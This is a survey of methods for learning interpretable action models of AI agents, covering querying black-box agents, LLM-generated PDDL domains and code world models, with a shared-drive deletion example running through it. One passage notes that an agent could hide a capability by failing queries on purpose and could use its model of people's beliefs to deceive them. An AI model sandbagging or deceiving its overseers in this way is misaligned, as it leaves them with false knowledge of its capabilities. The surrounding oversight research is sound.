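The program needs the names of the agent's commands, a simulator in which the agent can carry them out, and a list of predicates that the user understands. Each question consists of a starting state and a plan. The agent tries the plan in the simulator and answers with the number of steps it completed and the state it reached. The agent doesn't have to know the user's predicates or describe its own rules.

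Checking every possible model would take too long. A predicate can be true, false or absent in an action's preconditions and in its effects, and two of the nine combinations are redundant, leaving seven. With four predicates and two actions, the file agent has 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, possible models. The program therefore considers one predicate at a time in one action's preconditions or effects, and compares the three forms it could take there.

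Suppose the program has established that delete(f) requires the file to exist, and now considers whether backed-up(f) is a precondition. The notes have no backup and the report has one:

| Candidate | delete(notes), no backup | delete(report), with backup |
|---|---|---|
| The file must have a backup | fails | succeeds |
| The file must not have a backup | succeeds | fails |
| Backups make no difference | succeeds | succeeds |

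The program's first query is what happens if the agent executes delete(notes). If the notes disappear, the first candidate is wrong. A query about delete(report) then rules out one of the other two.

A failure is harder to interpret, because it may be due to something the program hasn't accounted for yet, such as the notes being open in someone's editor. The program therefore doesn't discard a candidate straight away. It looks for a state with the same facts plus some others where the command works, then tests the additional facts. If delete(notes) succeeds once the notes have a backup and nothing else has changed, backed-up(f) must be a precondition.

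Questioning can correct SAM's error of listing a backup as a precondition for deleting a file when people made backups only out of caution. A single question in a simulator would show that the drive will delete the only copy of a file. However, the answer describes what the command can do, and an agent with that command might still choose to make a backup every time.

### Using a planner to find the questions

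To distinguish between two candidates, the program combines them into one domain model, in which an action is available if either candidate allows it. It sets the goal as any state where the candidates disagree, gives this problem to an ordinary planner, and uses the resulting plan as its question. For example, if the candidates disagree about whether deletion also destroys the backup, the planner might return back-up(notes) followed by delete(notes), because the difference shows only when there is a backup to destroy.

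Rejecting a candidate early also rules out every more detailed model that contains it. If no question can tell two models apart, the program keeps both, since they predict the same results for every plan. Verma and colleagues prove that the program always finishes and that every model it returns is equivalent to the agent's, whereas SAM has no such stopping point.

In the main experiments, models from the planning competitions served as the hidden agent. The table shows some of the results. The second column lists the number of ways to fill the predicates with an action's parameters, and the fourth lists the number of places where the program had to choose between three forms.

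| Domain | Filled predicates | Actions | Places to decide | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 1,476 | 370 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

Each question took a few hundredths of a second or less on average, except in Freecell, where it took more than two seconds. The program also found the correct models of two simulated games that output their states as images, after the researchers wrote a classifier to detect each predicate.

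Verma and colleagues compared their program with FAMA, which learns from traces. FAMA sometimes came close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy fluctuated as it received more traces, so a user wouldn't have known when to stop. It ran out of memory on Freecell and Barman, and could not learn a puzzle that needed negative preconditions. The researchers gave FAMA random traces of three actions each, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing good questions from FAMA's own weaknesses. Running FAMA on the traces that the questions produced would have been more informative.

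### From keystrokes to capabilities

A user may learn little about what an agent can achieve from a list of its commands. In a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the commands are keystrokes, but a user wants to know whether the agent can defeat the monster or fetch the key. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, call these larger achievements capabilities. Capabilities depend on how well the agent plans, so a software update can change them even if the keystrokes stay the same.

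The program discovers capabilities in two phases. It first gives the agent random tasks and translates the states along the way into the user's predicates. Many keystrokes change nothing that these predicates can express, so the program drops the repeated states. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability, and the program merges candidates that differ only in the objects involved. In the second phase, it completes the preconditions and effects by asking whether the agent can get from one state to another, which the agent attempts using its own methods. In one of the resulting descriptions, a player next to a living monster can defeat it and leave its cell empty.

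The researchers tested the method on four games with two kinds of agent. One kind searched for a route to the requested state, and the other followed hand-written policies. The policy agents nearly always needed more questions, because they often failed to reach a requested state that lay off their usual path. Such a failure may mean only that the agent wouldn't normally go there, which is useful for an overseer to know but doesn't mean the agent can't reach that state.

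To find out whether the descriptions helped people, the team recruited 108 participants online and divided them into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of the keystrokes, and the other read descriptions of six learned capabilities and chose a short label for each. Both groups then saw five pairs of images from the Zelda-like game and had to choose the sequence that led from the first to the second. After excluding people who failed a screening question, the researchers analysed 41 responses from the keystroke group and 43 from the capability group. (They report discarding 23 responses, but these figures imply 24.)

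The capability group answered more questions correctly and was significantly faster on all five. All 43 participants chose the right label for four of the capabilities. For going next to the door, 91% chose the right label. For picking up the key, 84% did, and the other 16% thought the player broke the key.

This is good evidence that people can read the descriptions, but the comparison favoured the capability group. Its members chose between short sequences of named achievements, while the others had to follow long strings of keystrokes and keep track of which way the player was facing. The study also didn't test whether a reader would notice a dangerous omission, such as a delete action that doesn't require a backup.

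People can also question an agent themselves. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, which lets users describe a kind of behaviour and shows them video clips of the agent doing it. Users still have to infer the rule from the clips, and Verma and colleagues point out that people often don't know which questions would reveal an agent's limits.

### Chance and learned agents

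The methods so far assume that an action always has the same result. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the approach to actions with random outcomes. In its example, a café robot that tries to pick up an item succeeds 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. The paper's program, QACE, has the agent run a policy, such as "if your hand is empty, pick up an item", several times. It first learns which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities by counting how often each occurs.

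The team tested QACE on five simulated agents, including a driver and a lift controller, and compared it on four of them with GLIB, which explores by setting the agent distant goals. QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB took to reach its best accuracy. GLIB did slightly better only on a warehouse robot with two capabilities. QACE's estimated probabilities become exact only with unlimited runs, and an outcome that never occurs during the questioning will be missing from the model. If a backup job fails on average once in a thousand runs, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs will show no failure.

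*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant for foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind chatbots and many agents. The program creates test tasks by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. It then discards the symbolic models that don't fit the results. The output is again a PDDL-style list of capabilities, with conditions and probabilities. Bramblett and colleagues prove that the learned models converge to correct ones, and report accurate results for several black-box systems.

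Choosing queries well should matter more for complicated agents. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of methods for understanding models that don't explain their decisions, reports that random queries often miss the informative branches of deeper decision rules. It recommends that the auditing program choose each query based on earlier answers.

But a language-model agent may not behave as a schema requires. After testing delete(f) on a few files, the auditor's program generalizes the results to every file with the same predicates. The agent might treat a file called "temp" differently from one called "contract", or change its behaviour because of a sentence inside the file. The learned model won't capture such differences unless someone supplies predicates for them.

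*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) builds the agent itself out of readable predicates and weighted rules. The training procedure selects versions of the agent that score well on the task, answer questions about their behaviour and predict the results of actions. An auditor can read the rules the agent uses, but the method doesn't help with existing neural-network agents.

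### Wrong answers, simulators and updates

The proof of correctness shows only that the learned model matches whatever produced the answers. In the experiments, the answers came from running a simulator, so the agent couldn't simply misreport the outcome. Verma and colleagues also suggest asking agents with a reliable internal simulator to predict the outcome themselves, in which case the model would describe the agent's beliefs about itself.

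An agent could also hide a capability by failing on purpose, and the program would record that the agent couldn't do the task. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an agent able to model what people believe about it can use this ability to deceive them as well as to explain itself. A single accidental wrong answer, such as one caused by a misread image, could also permanently eliminate the correct model, because the program doesn't reconsider candidates it has rejected.

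Errors in the simulator also carry over into the learned model. If a simulated drive keeps backups forever, questioning the agent there won't reveal that the real service deletes them after thirty days. Questioning the agent on the live drive would avoid this, but asking it to delete the notes without a backup could destroy them. An auditor could use dummy files, but would have to wait thirty days to see the backups expire. Verma and colleagues leave open when it is safe to test an agent in the real world.

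After the agent is updated, the auditor can ask all the questions again. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a method that needs fewer questions. It starts from the old model and uses a few observations of the updated agent to decide what to ask. A change that doesn't affect those observations may be harder to find. An agent that learns continuously could also change during the questioning, so that early and late answers describe different behaviour.

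### When the user's vocabulary is too small

Sometimes a program can detect that the predicates are inadequate. In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), users supply the concepts and then ask why an agent didn't follow some other plan. If that plan would fail, the program looks for a missing precondition at the step that fails. It lists every concept absent from the state at that step and then, much as SAM does, removes any that is also absent from a similar state in which the action works. If no concepts remain, the program reports that the user's concepts can't explain the failure.

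Suppose the drive prevents files under legal hold from being deleted, and a user asks why the agent didn't delete the notes, which are under legal hold. The user's concepts cover only whether a file exists, has a backup or is open. The notes exist, have a backup and are closed, but so does a report that the agent can delete. None of the user's concepts distinguishes the two files, so the list ends up empty. The user learns that a concept is missing, but not that it is legal hold.

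The concepts may be inadequate even when there is no warning, because a coincidence in the sample can leave an irrelevant concept on the list, as it can with SAM. The program also calculates a probability for each explanation that accounts for errors in the classifiers that detect the concepts.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and on versions of Sokoban. Students unfamiliar with the research suggested the concepts for Sokoban. The method found the right explanation in every case, but its confidence was only 51% in one case where the missing precondition was a very common concept.

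They also ran two user studies with graduate students. In 19 of 20 responses in the first study, participants preferred an explanation that included the missing precondition to one that only identified the failed action. For explanations of why a plan would cost more, they preferred the version with concepts in 16 of 20 responses. In the second study, participants played a Sokoban game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. After an impossible move, 23 saw the missing precondition in words, and 25 saw a map highlighting the parts of the screen an AI agent would focus on. The first group took 44 seconds on average to finish and the second took 134. The first group read exactly what they had overlooked, so their large advantage isn't surprising, but an overseer would want the same information.

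*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simplified model that should answer a chosen set of questions about a system. If even the best explanation of the permitted kind makes many errors, no explanation of that kind is adequate. An auditor who finds failures that the predicates can't account for therefore has a reason to look for new predicates. But if the drive doesn't enforce legal holds, deleting the notes causes no such failure, so questioning gives the auditor no more reason than traces did to add the missing predicate.

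## Domain models written by language models

A language model might propose the predicate for legal holds that neither traces nor questions could reveal, because its training text contains a lot about them. Researchers now use language models to write whole domain models from descriptions in ordinary language, and in one 2026 test the resulting domain models produced working plans for about nine in ten problems. The automatic checks in these systems are good at finding errors that stop a planner from reaching its goal, but poor at finding a missing safety precondition, because omitting one makes the goal easier to reach.

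### From a description to a domain model

In these systems a language model does the drafting in place of a knowledge engineer, and other programs look for the mistakes. A typical system works like this:

1. A person describes the task in ordinary language and names the available actions.
2. The language model writes the predicates and an action schema for each action.
3. A parser checks the syntax and reports faults such as a precondition with an undeclared predicate.
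4. A planner tries to solve a sample problem with the new model.
5. The language model revises its draft in response to the errors, and the checks run again.

*LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 papers on using language models to write domain models. Guan and colleagues (2023), who built one early system, believed that a language model could not write a working domain model in a single query. Their system built the domain model piece by piece, adding to a shared list of predicates as it went, and people corrected the errors that the syntax checker could not find. Many later systems have tried to remove the need for human correction.

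### Two systems from 2026

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model choose its own next step, much as a coding agent does. The model can create, read and edit the PDDL files, check their syntax or run a planner. Once there is a plan, it can also request a review, in which a second call to the same model compares the plan with the original description without seeing the PDDL. In Ring and Peg, a puzzle where a robot arm sorts coloured rings, the review can reveal that a plan moves a ring from underneath another one.

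The team tested PDDLCoder on 106 problems from four domains. The problem descriptions gave the objects, starting state, goal and actions, but no predicates, preconditions or effects. A separate simulator, which the system could not consult while writing, executed each plan. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, PDDLCoder produced working plans for 89.6% of the problems. The best earlier generator, as adapted by the team, produced them for 45.3%. When the same language model reasoned step by step and wrote the plan directly, it solved 74.5% of the problems, but none with more than 100 objects. This approach also produced no domain model for an overseer to read. The team ran each configuration only once.

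LLM-DMGR, which Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, follows a more fixed sequence. It first extracts relations such as (robot, at, room) from the description and looks up the words in two lexical databases. The language model then writes the actions one at a time, with up to three rounds of checks on each for syntax errors and duplicated predicates, such as tile-clear and tile-free. Next, two planners try a single sample problem. If both fail, two language-model agents each interpret one planner's output and debate what to change, and a third turns the debate into instructions for revising the domain model.

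Liu and colleagues tested LLM-DMGR on ten domains from the planning competitions, with ten new problems for each. Its domain models solved 95% of the problems with DeepSeek v4 Flash and 93% with GPT-5-mini, compared with 53% and 71% for a single attempt by the same language models. Simply asking the language models to reason step by step achieved much of that improvement, with 86% and 84% solved. LLM-DMGR solved every problem in nine domains. In the tenth, Barman, where a robot mixes drinks, it solved 47% and 33%.

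These rates look similar to PDDLCoder's but measure something weaker. Liu and colleagues count a problem as solved if a planner finds a plan inside the generated model, and they did not run those plans anywhere else.

### Four tests and a missing precondition

Suppose a company writes that its agent tidies a shared drive and can back up and delete files. It doesn't mention that deletion requires a backup, and the language model returns this schema:

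```
delete(f)
  preconditions:  exists(f)
  deletes:        exists(f)
  adds:           nothing
```

The goal is to get rid of the notes, which have no backup. Researchers score generated models with four kinds of test, and this one passes the first two:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the model parse? | Yes |
| Does it yield a plan? | Yes, delete(notes) |
| Does the plan work in a reference model that has the backup rule? | No, because backed-up(notes) is false |
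| Does the model match the reference? | No, because delete(f) lacks one of its two preconditions |

Both tests that expose the error need a reference in which somebody has already written the rule. The third test also needs a problem whose plan breaks that rule. If the goal were to delete the report, which has a backup, the plan would work in the reference too, and the test would miss the error. Trying the plan on the real drive would not expose the error if the drive deletes files with or without backups.

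For the fourth test, researchers often use a score called F1. Let *P* be the share of the generated preconditions that also appear in the reference, and *R* the share of the reference's preconditions that appear in the generated model. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For this version of delete(f), *P* is 1 and *R* is ½, so F1 is about 0.67.

*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the first and fourth tests to 16 language models on 101 domains. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote valid PDDL for 89.1% of the domains after up to three rounds of syntax correction, but its F1 was only 65.0 out of 100 for preconditions and 67.3 for effects. Domains that failed to parse seem to have counted as zero, in which case the average precondition F1 for valid domains would be about 73. The team also examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors by hand and found that most came from leaving out essential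 preconditions or effects.

Better checking has raised both the share of valid domain models and the F1 score for preconditions, but the F1 score remains far lower. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) added an agent that searches the web for missing background knowledge and two more that test the draft. With GPT-4.1-mini, 93.1% of its domain models on the same benchmark were valid, compared with 78.2% for an earlier method with syntax correction. F1 for preconditions was 63.7, compared with 49.3 for the earlier method.

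PDDLCoder's results show the gap between the second and third tests. The table sorts the 106 problems by the furthest stage each reached:

| Language model | Invalid PDDL | Valid, but no plan | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |

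Almost every valid model yielded a plan, so finding a plan is weak evidence that the model is right. With Qwen, 49 of the 60 plans failed.

A domain model can also lack preconditions and still solve every test problem. In Miconic, a domain about a lift, LLM-DMGR with DeepSeek solved all the problems, although its models contained only 93% of the reference's preconditions. Liu and colleagues had people confirm each match, so that a different name for the same predicate didn't count as an omission.

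Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, compared models by their behavior rather than their contents. They generated models for 30 drone domains, then ran each generated plan in the reference model and each reference plan in the generated model. The generated models solved up to 95% of the problems. Reference plans ran in the generated models more often than generated plans ran in the reference models. Missing preconditions would produce this pattern, because a model that is too permissive allows incorrect plans as well as correct ones.

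### Planner feedback works in one direction

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that a planner does catch. A language model writes a delivery problem but omits the connection between two locations. The truck can't move, so the planner fails, and its error report helps the language model add the missing connection.

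A missing precondition, by contrast, makes a plan easier to find. LLM-DMGR stops revising as soon as either planner finds a plan for the sample problem. If the faulty delete(f) reaches the planning stage, the planner immediately returns delete(notes) and the revision ends.

Revising a model until a plan appears can also introduce a dangerous error. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) includes instructions for an agent that adds missing facts to the initial state when the planner can't find a plan without them. The agent may add only facts that must be true according to the specification. Suppose delete(f) requires backed-up(f), but the backup service is down, so the planner correctly reports that nobody can delete the notes. Adding backed-up(notes) would produce a plan, but the planner's report doesn't show whether a backup exists. If one exists and the description left it out, the addition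 would be a sensible correction. Otherwise, carrying out the plan would destroy the only copy.

Feedback can catch omissions if it draws on a correct model. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) computes landmarks from a reference domain. A landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every valid plan. Any valid plan for deleting the notes must include back-up(notes), so the one-step plan would prompt a message that this action is missing. A company that needs a new domain model has no reference domain, but its experts could still write down a few such requirements, as the Remote Agent's engineers did for their test oracle.

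### Repairing a flawed model

Language models can use the meaning of names, which gives them one advantage over a planner or a symbolic repair program. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* tested this by having fifteen language models propose repairs to 12 competition domains with randomly added errors. In one condition the models received only the flawed domain, and in the other they also received good plans that the repaired version should accept and bad plans it should reject.

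The baseline was the program by Lin and colleagues that finds the smallest repair consistent with all the plans. It ignores names and picks arbitrarily between repairs of equal size. Its repairs matched the true corrections with an F1 of 0.49, while GLM 5.2, the best language model, reached 0.87 *without* seeing any plans. Names can help identify the right repair. With the faulty delete(f), for example, a predicate called backed-up strongly suggests what is missing, and the word "delete" makes it implausible that the file must not exist beforehand.

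However, GLM's repairs satisfied only 82% of the test plans on average, and only 6% in Thoughtful, a card game. Supplying the plans raised the best average to 92%, achieved by DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the result for Thoughtful was again 6%. The symbolic program's repairs satisfy every test by design. The study therefore recommends having a language model rank the plausible repairs and a symbolic program ensure that the chosen one passes the tests.

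Scores are rising quickly. At default settings and without plans, the best model released in 2025 had an F1 of 0.53, and the best from 2026 had 0.85. But relying on names would remain a weakness even in a much better model. The researchers left out one domain because its author had deliberately used misleading names. Names in company software can also be misleading unintentionally. For example, if backed-up(f) only means that a backup job has started, a language model may wrongly assume, as a human reader might, that f has been backed up.

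### When the same model writes and reviews

Since a planner can't detect a missing rule, many systems use a language model to review the result. Without its plan reviewer, for example, PDDLCoder solved 73 of the 106 problems instead of 95, and the number of plans that failed in the simulator rose from 9 to 28.

A preliminary experiment for *Text2World* gave less encouraging evidence about such reviews. People and a language model separately looked for errors in generated actions, and their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

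Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, studied an easier task, in which the domain model is already correct and the language model writes only the problem file. GPT-4.1-mini wrote each file and also checked it against the description. The system accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, yielded a valid plan and passed this check. On problems involving time or numerical quantities, the system accepted 73% of the files when the model had an example to follow, but only 7% matched the reference. Matching the reference is a strict standard, because a file can differ from it and still be faithful to the description.

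The researchers therefore judged 24 files by hand against the descriptions alone. The critic agreed with them on 13. It rejected 8 of the 17 faithful files and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. Rejecting a faithful file can also make it worse, because the writer then changes it. In one group of domains, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% after revision. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern of frequent acceptance and less reliable matching.

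The audit shows that the critic was unreliable, but not whether it tended to miss the same things as the writer. This could greatly affect how many faults go undetected. Suppose the writer omits the backup rule in one domain model out of ten, and the critic overlooks one omission in five. If these errors are independent, two domain models in a hundred will have an undetected fault. If both errors come from the same misreading of the description, the critic will overlook nearly every omission, and the figure will be close to ten in a hundred. Researchers could test this by having a different language model review the same files.

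PDDLCoder reduces one source of shared error by hiding the PDDL from the reviewer, so the writer's encoding of the task can't influence the review. But the writer and reviewer still work from the same description and have the same training. Preece's advice about expert systems, that a second model should come from different experts, also applies here. A reviewer from another developer would be an improvement, though it may have learned from much of the same text. A person who runs the backup service would be a better source.

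### Famous puzzles

Most of these tests use puzzles whose PDDL has been online for years, so a language model may be recalling a domain instead of working it out. The repair study acknowledges this possibility for its own results. LLM-DMGR's ten domains all come from the planning competitions, and three of PDDLCoder's four are also well known.

*Text2World* tested whether GPT-4 had memorized its domains. GPT-4 was given the first 20 tokens (short pieces of text) of each domain and asked to complete the rest, and the test counted how many ten-token sequences nearly matched the original. The average rate was 0.04, compared with 0.47 for the domains in two earlier studies. This suggests that memorization was not a serious problem for GPT-4 in early 2025, but later models may have trained on *Text2World*.

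PDDLCoder's fourth domain, Ring and Peg, was new. The full system solved 93% of its problems, about the same rate as in the best of the older domains, so the system doesn't depend on having seen the answer in training. But without the plan reviewer, the rate for Ring and Peg fell to 40%, while the rates for the three classic domains stayed between 72% and 90%. The model may have remembered the rules of the classics from training, or the rule against moving a ring from under another may be easy to overlook because the description leaves it implicit. A company's shared drive is more like Ring and Peg than like the classics, since its rules are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

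### Who knows the rule

Language models remove much of the labour of writing a domain model. PDDLCoder and LLM-DMGR both produce PDDL without a person correcting the drafts, and someone who has never seen the notation can describe the task. Language models could also reduce the work of maintaining a domain model. DEC's XCON needed about sixty rule changes a week. A language model could draft such changes from a product announcement, though someone at DEC would still have had to check them. None of these language-model experiments followed a domain model through months of changes.

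The experiments also leave out most of the work of establishing the facts. For LLM-DMGR, a language model translated finished PDDL domains into English and people checked the translations, so the descriptions reflect what the original modeller had decided was relevant. A manager describing a shared drive from memory may forget a relevant fact, such as that the backup service discards copies after thirty days. *Agent2World*'s web search could find the service's public manual, but not a private contract with a shorter limit.

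Tantakoun and colleagues point out that most systems generate a single domain model, which may not contain all the constraints the user had in mind. They recommend generating several. Comparing the drafts could help an overseer decide what to ask. If three drafts of delete(f) require a backup and two don't, the overseer can ask the person who runs the drive whether a backup is required. The comparison won't reveal a rule that every draft omits.

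Language models may be most useful for suggesting what nobody thought to include in a domain model. A current model would probably mention legal holds if asked what could go wrong when an agent deletes company files. The benchmarks don't reward such suggestions. The repair study forbids new predicates, and *Text2World* would treat a legal-hold precondition as superfluous if the reference lacked it. The suggestion would be worth having on a real drive even if it lowered the score, but someone would still have to get a list of held files from the legal department and keep it current.

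## World models written as program code

A language model can write a domain's rules as an ordinary program instead of in PDDL. This code world model is usually a Python program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes the language model as the author of such a world model. Once the program is written, running it is enough to predict what an action will do. Developers usually accept the program if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions, but this test can miss a rule that rarely matters in the sample and often matters to a planner. A 2026 experiment measured how much harm this does.

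### From rules and recordings to a program

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tried the method on ten games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. It works like this:

1. The system records five games of random legal moves.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the written rules and the recordings. It then writes functions that return the legal moves, the next state, the reward and whether the game is over.
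3. Each recorded transition becomes a set of tests. The share of tests the program passes is its transition accuracy.
4. The language model repairs the program using the error messages, until every test passes or it has used up its 500 attempts.
5. To choose a move, Monte Carlo tree search plays out 1,000 imagined games inside the program.

In games with hidden cards, the language model also writes a function that guesses what the player can't see.

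The programs then played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves. Players were not told which moves were legal, and a player forfeited if it made an illegal move or failed to produce a move. The table combines the results of 200 matches of each of the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw.

| Game | Program won | Drawn | Gemini won | Program's wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
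| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 195 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166 | 8 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War (new) | 68 | 14 | 118 | 16 |

The wins at backgammon and chess mostly show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not follow the rules. The results at Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence that searching through a program produces stronger play. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, so the margins are little evidence of how current models would compare.

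The method failed on gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. After 500 attempts, the program still passed only 78% of its tests. It beat Gemini because Gemini forfeited almost every game, but it forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the true rules.

Passing every test did not guarantee good play either. The Hand of War program passed them all and predicted 98% of new transitions correctly, yet it lost most of its games, 50 of them by forfeit. Lehrach and colleagues write that neither side clearly won any of the fully visible games when the programs played against the same search with the true rules. But their results table shows that the backgammon program lost 185 of 200 games, although it predicted 99.93% of new transitions correctly. The cause could be a rare wrong transition or something else, such as how the search handled the dice.

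### A program that passes the test and loses

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, set up a case where the cause is known. The game is a small chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Aguilar Martín added one rule: if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Previously, such games were draws.

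The rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or 2.5%. Random players blunder, and their games last 32 moves on average. Players who search ahead protect their generals, so their games reach the limit much more often. Aguilar Martín says the rule decides about half of these games. That seems too high, because only 43% of them reached the limit in one of the paper's experiments and 28% in another. By any of these figures, though, the rule matters far more in competent play than in random play.

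The main comparison used two hand-written programs that were identical except that one lacked the new rule. Each played 2,400 games against a search that used the true rules, with the same computing budget. In a second comparison, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from the complete rules and 20 from rules that left out the new one. Each program had to match every transition in about 40 random games before it could play. Draws count as half a win:

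| Program used by the search | Win rate | Shortfall from an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, true rules | 49.5% | |
| Hand-written, one rule missing | 40.4% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, complete rules | 47.1% | 2.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, one rule missing | 34.5% | 15.4 points |

The missing rule alone caused a loss of 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7). The language model's programs did worse, probably because they had other small faults too.

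Of the 20 programs written from incomplete rules, nine passed the test and went on to play. None of those nine had been tested on a game decided by the missing rule. Ten others were tested on such a game, and all ten failed, as they should have. The remaining program failed for an unrelated reason. So the test caught the omission whenever the sample included a game decided by the missing rule, but whether it included one depended on chance.

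Average accuracy did not reveal the missing rule. The programs that lacked it were still right about at least 98% of the states their own searches visited, because the states they got wrong made up less than 1% of those visited. But those states came at the end of close games. A search without the rule evaluates them as draws, so it has no reason to keep an extra piece, while its opponent does.

### How a rare rule escapes

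If a rule shows up in a fraction *r* of independent samples, the chance that *N* samples all miss it is

(1 − *r*)ᴺ

Suppose the backup service on the shared drive skips files over ten gigabytes, and one recorded action in 1,000 is an attempt to back up such a file. A random sample of 300 actions has a 74% chance of containing no such attempt. The chance is 61% with 500 actions and falls below 5% at about 3,000. With a sample of 300 or 500, a program that wrongly predicts a backup for every file, but is otherwise correct, will usually get a perfect score.

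If someone asks an agent to free up space, a sensible planner starts with the largest files, so its first plan may be to "back up" a huge video and delete it. The missing rule, which rarely mattered in the records, affects nearly everything this agent does.

The rule in the chess variant is about as rare. It decides 2.5% of random games, which average 32 moves, so it comes up in roughly one transition in 1,300. The chance of missing it is 36% in 40 games and about 5% in 120. Rechecking the same 40 games after each repair doesn't lower the 36%, because *N* counts only new games. With five recorded games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, the chance of missing it would be 88%, though their language model also had the full rules.

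In two robot simulations in *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026), the recordings contain few examples of a physical limit that matters for planning. In one, a program models a two-jointed arm whose elbow can't bend past a certain angle. The recordings rarely reach that angle, so leaving out the limit barely changes the program's error on new data, but the planner then plans movements to positions the arm can't reach. Removing the limit from one successful program cut its success rate from close to 100% to 83%. In the other simulation, only 21 of 892 recorded transitions touch a wall, and planning with the revised programs still produced routes through it.

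### Testing where the planner goes

The obvious remedy is to test the program on the situations a planner will seek out. When Aguilar Martín added competently played games to the sample, a program without the rule scored 99.96% instead of 100%. That exposes the fault if the test requires a perfect score, but the program would have passed at a threshold of 99.9%.

Another of Aguilar Martín's examples is Beacon, a game with hidden information designed to defeat random testing. A faulty function for guessing the hidden state made no errors in 2,000 random games but lost every game when used to play. Replacing one of those 2,000 with a game played by a search that used the true rules revealed four errors, enough to reject the function.

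That fix needs a player that already knows the true rules, which a company won't have for its shared drive. The company could still run the agent's plans on a test copy of the drive and compare each result with the program's prediction. It could also score each kind of event separately, so that common events don't dominate the score. Bai and Xiong did this for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. One part of the block received 87% of the contacts in the test data, and giving every face equal weight raised the success rate from 46% to 80%. But separate scoring helps only with kinds of event that appear in the records at least occasionally.

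Ordinary software tools can also list the lines of a program that no test has run, a measure the Remote Agent's testers lacked for their planner. These tools can't detect a rule that the author left out, because they only check lines that are in the program.

### Starting from written rules

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) report much better results for programs written from complete rules. They described three small worlds in plain language: a software project, an orchard and a medical queue. In the project, for example, the number of new bugs at each step is a quarter of the "technical debt", rounded down. A small language model turned each description into a program. The researchers ran each program for 20 steps on eight scripts of actions and compared it with a hand-written version.

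All 24 runs of the program were exactly right, but none were when the same language model read the rules and predicted each state itself. Its errors accumulated because each step started from the previous prediction. Even a predictor that is right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, and a current one would do better, but a correct program makes no such errors however many steps it runs.

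The researchers also asked ten questions with values about ten times larger than usual. The project program answered all ten correctly, the language model answered four, and a small neural network trained on 10,000 recorded transitions answered none. Dividing by four works the same way for 400 as for 40, but the network had only fitted the range it was trained on. The comparison is uneven, because the program's author had the rules and the network had only examples, but it does show the advantage of having the rules.

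"Verified" means something weaker here than in the chess experiment. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it runs without breaking declared conditions, such as that a stock never falls below zero. With a weaker language model, every program passed these checks, but none was fully correct. Even an exact program matches only the written rules, so if the description of a drive omits large files, a faithful translation will omit them too.

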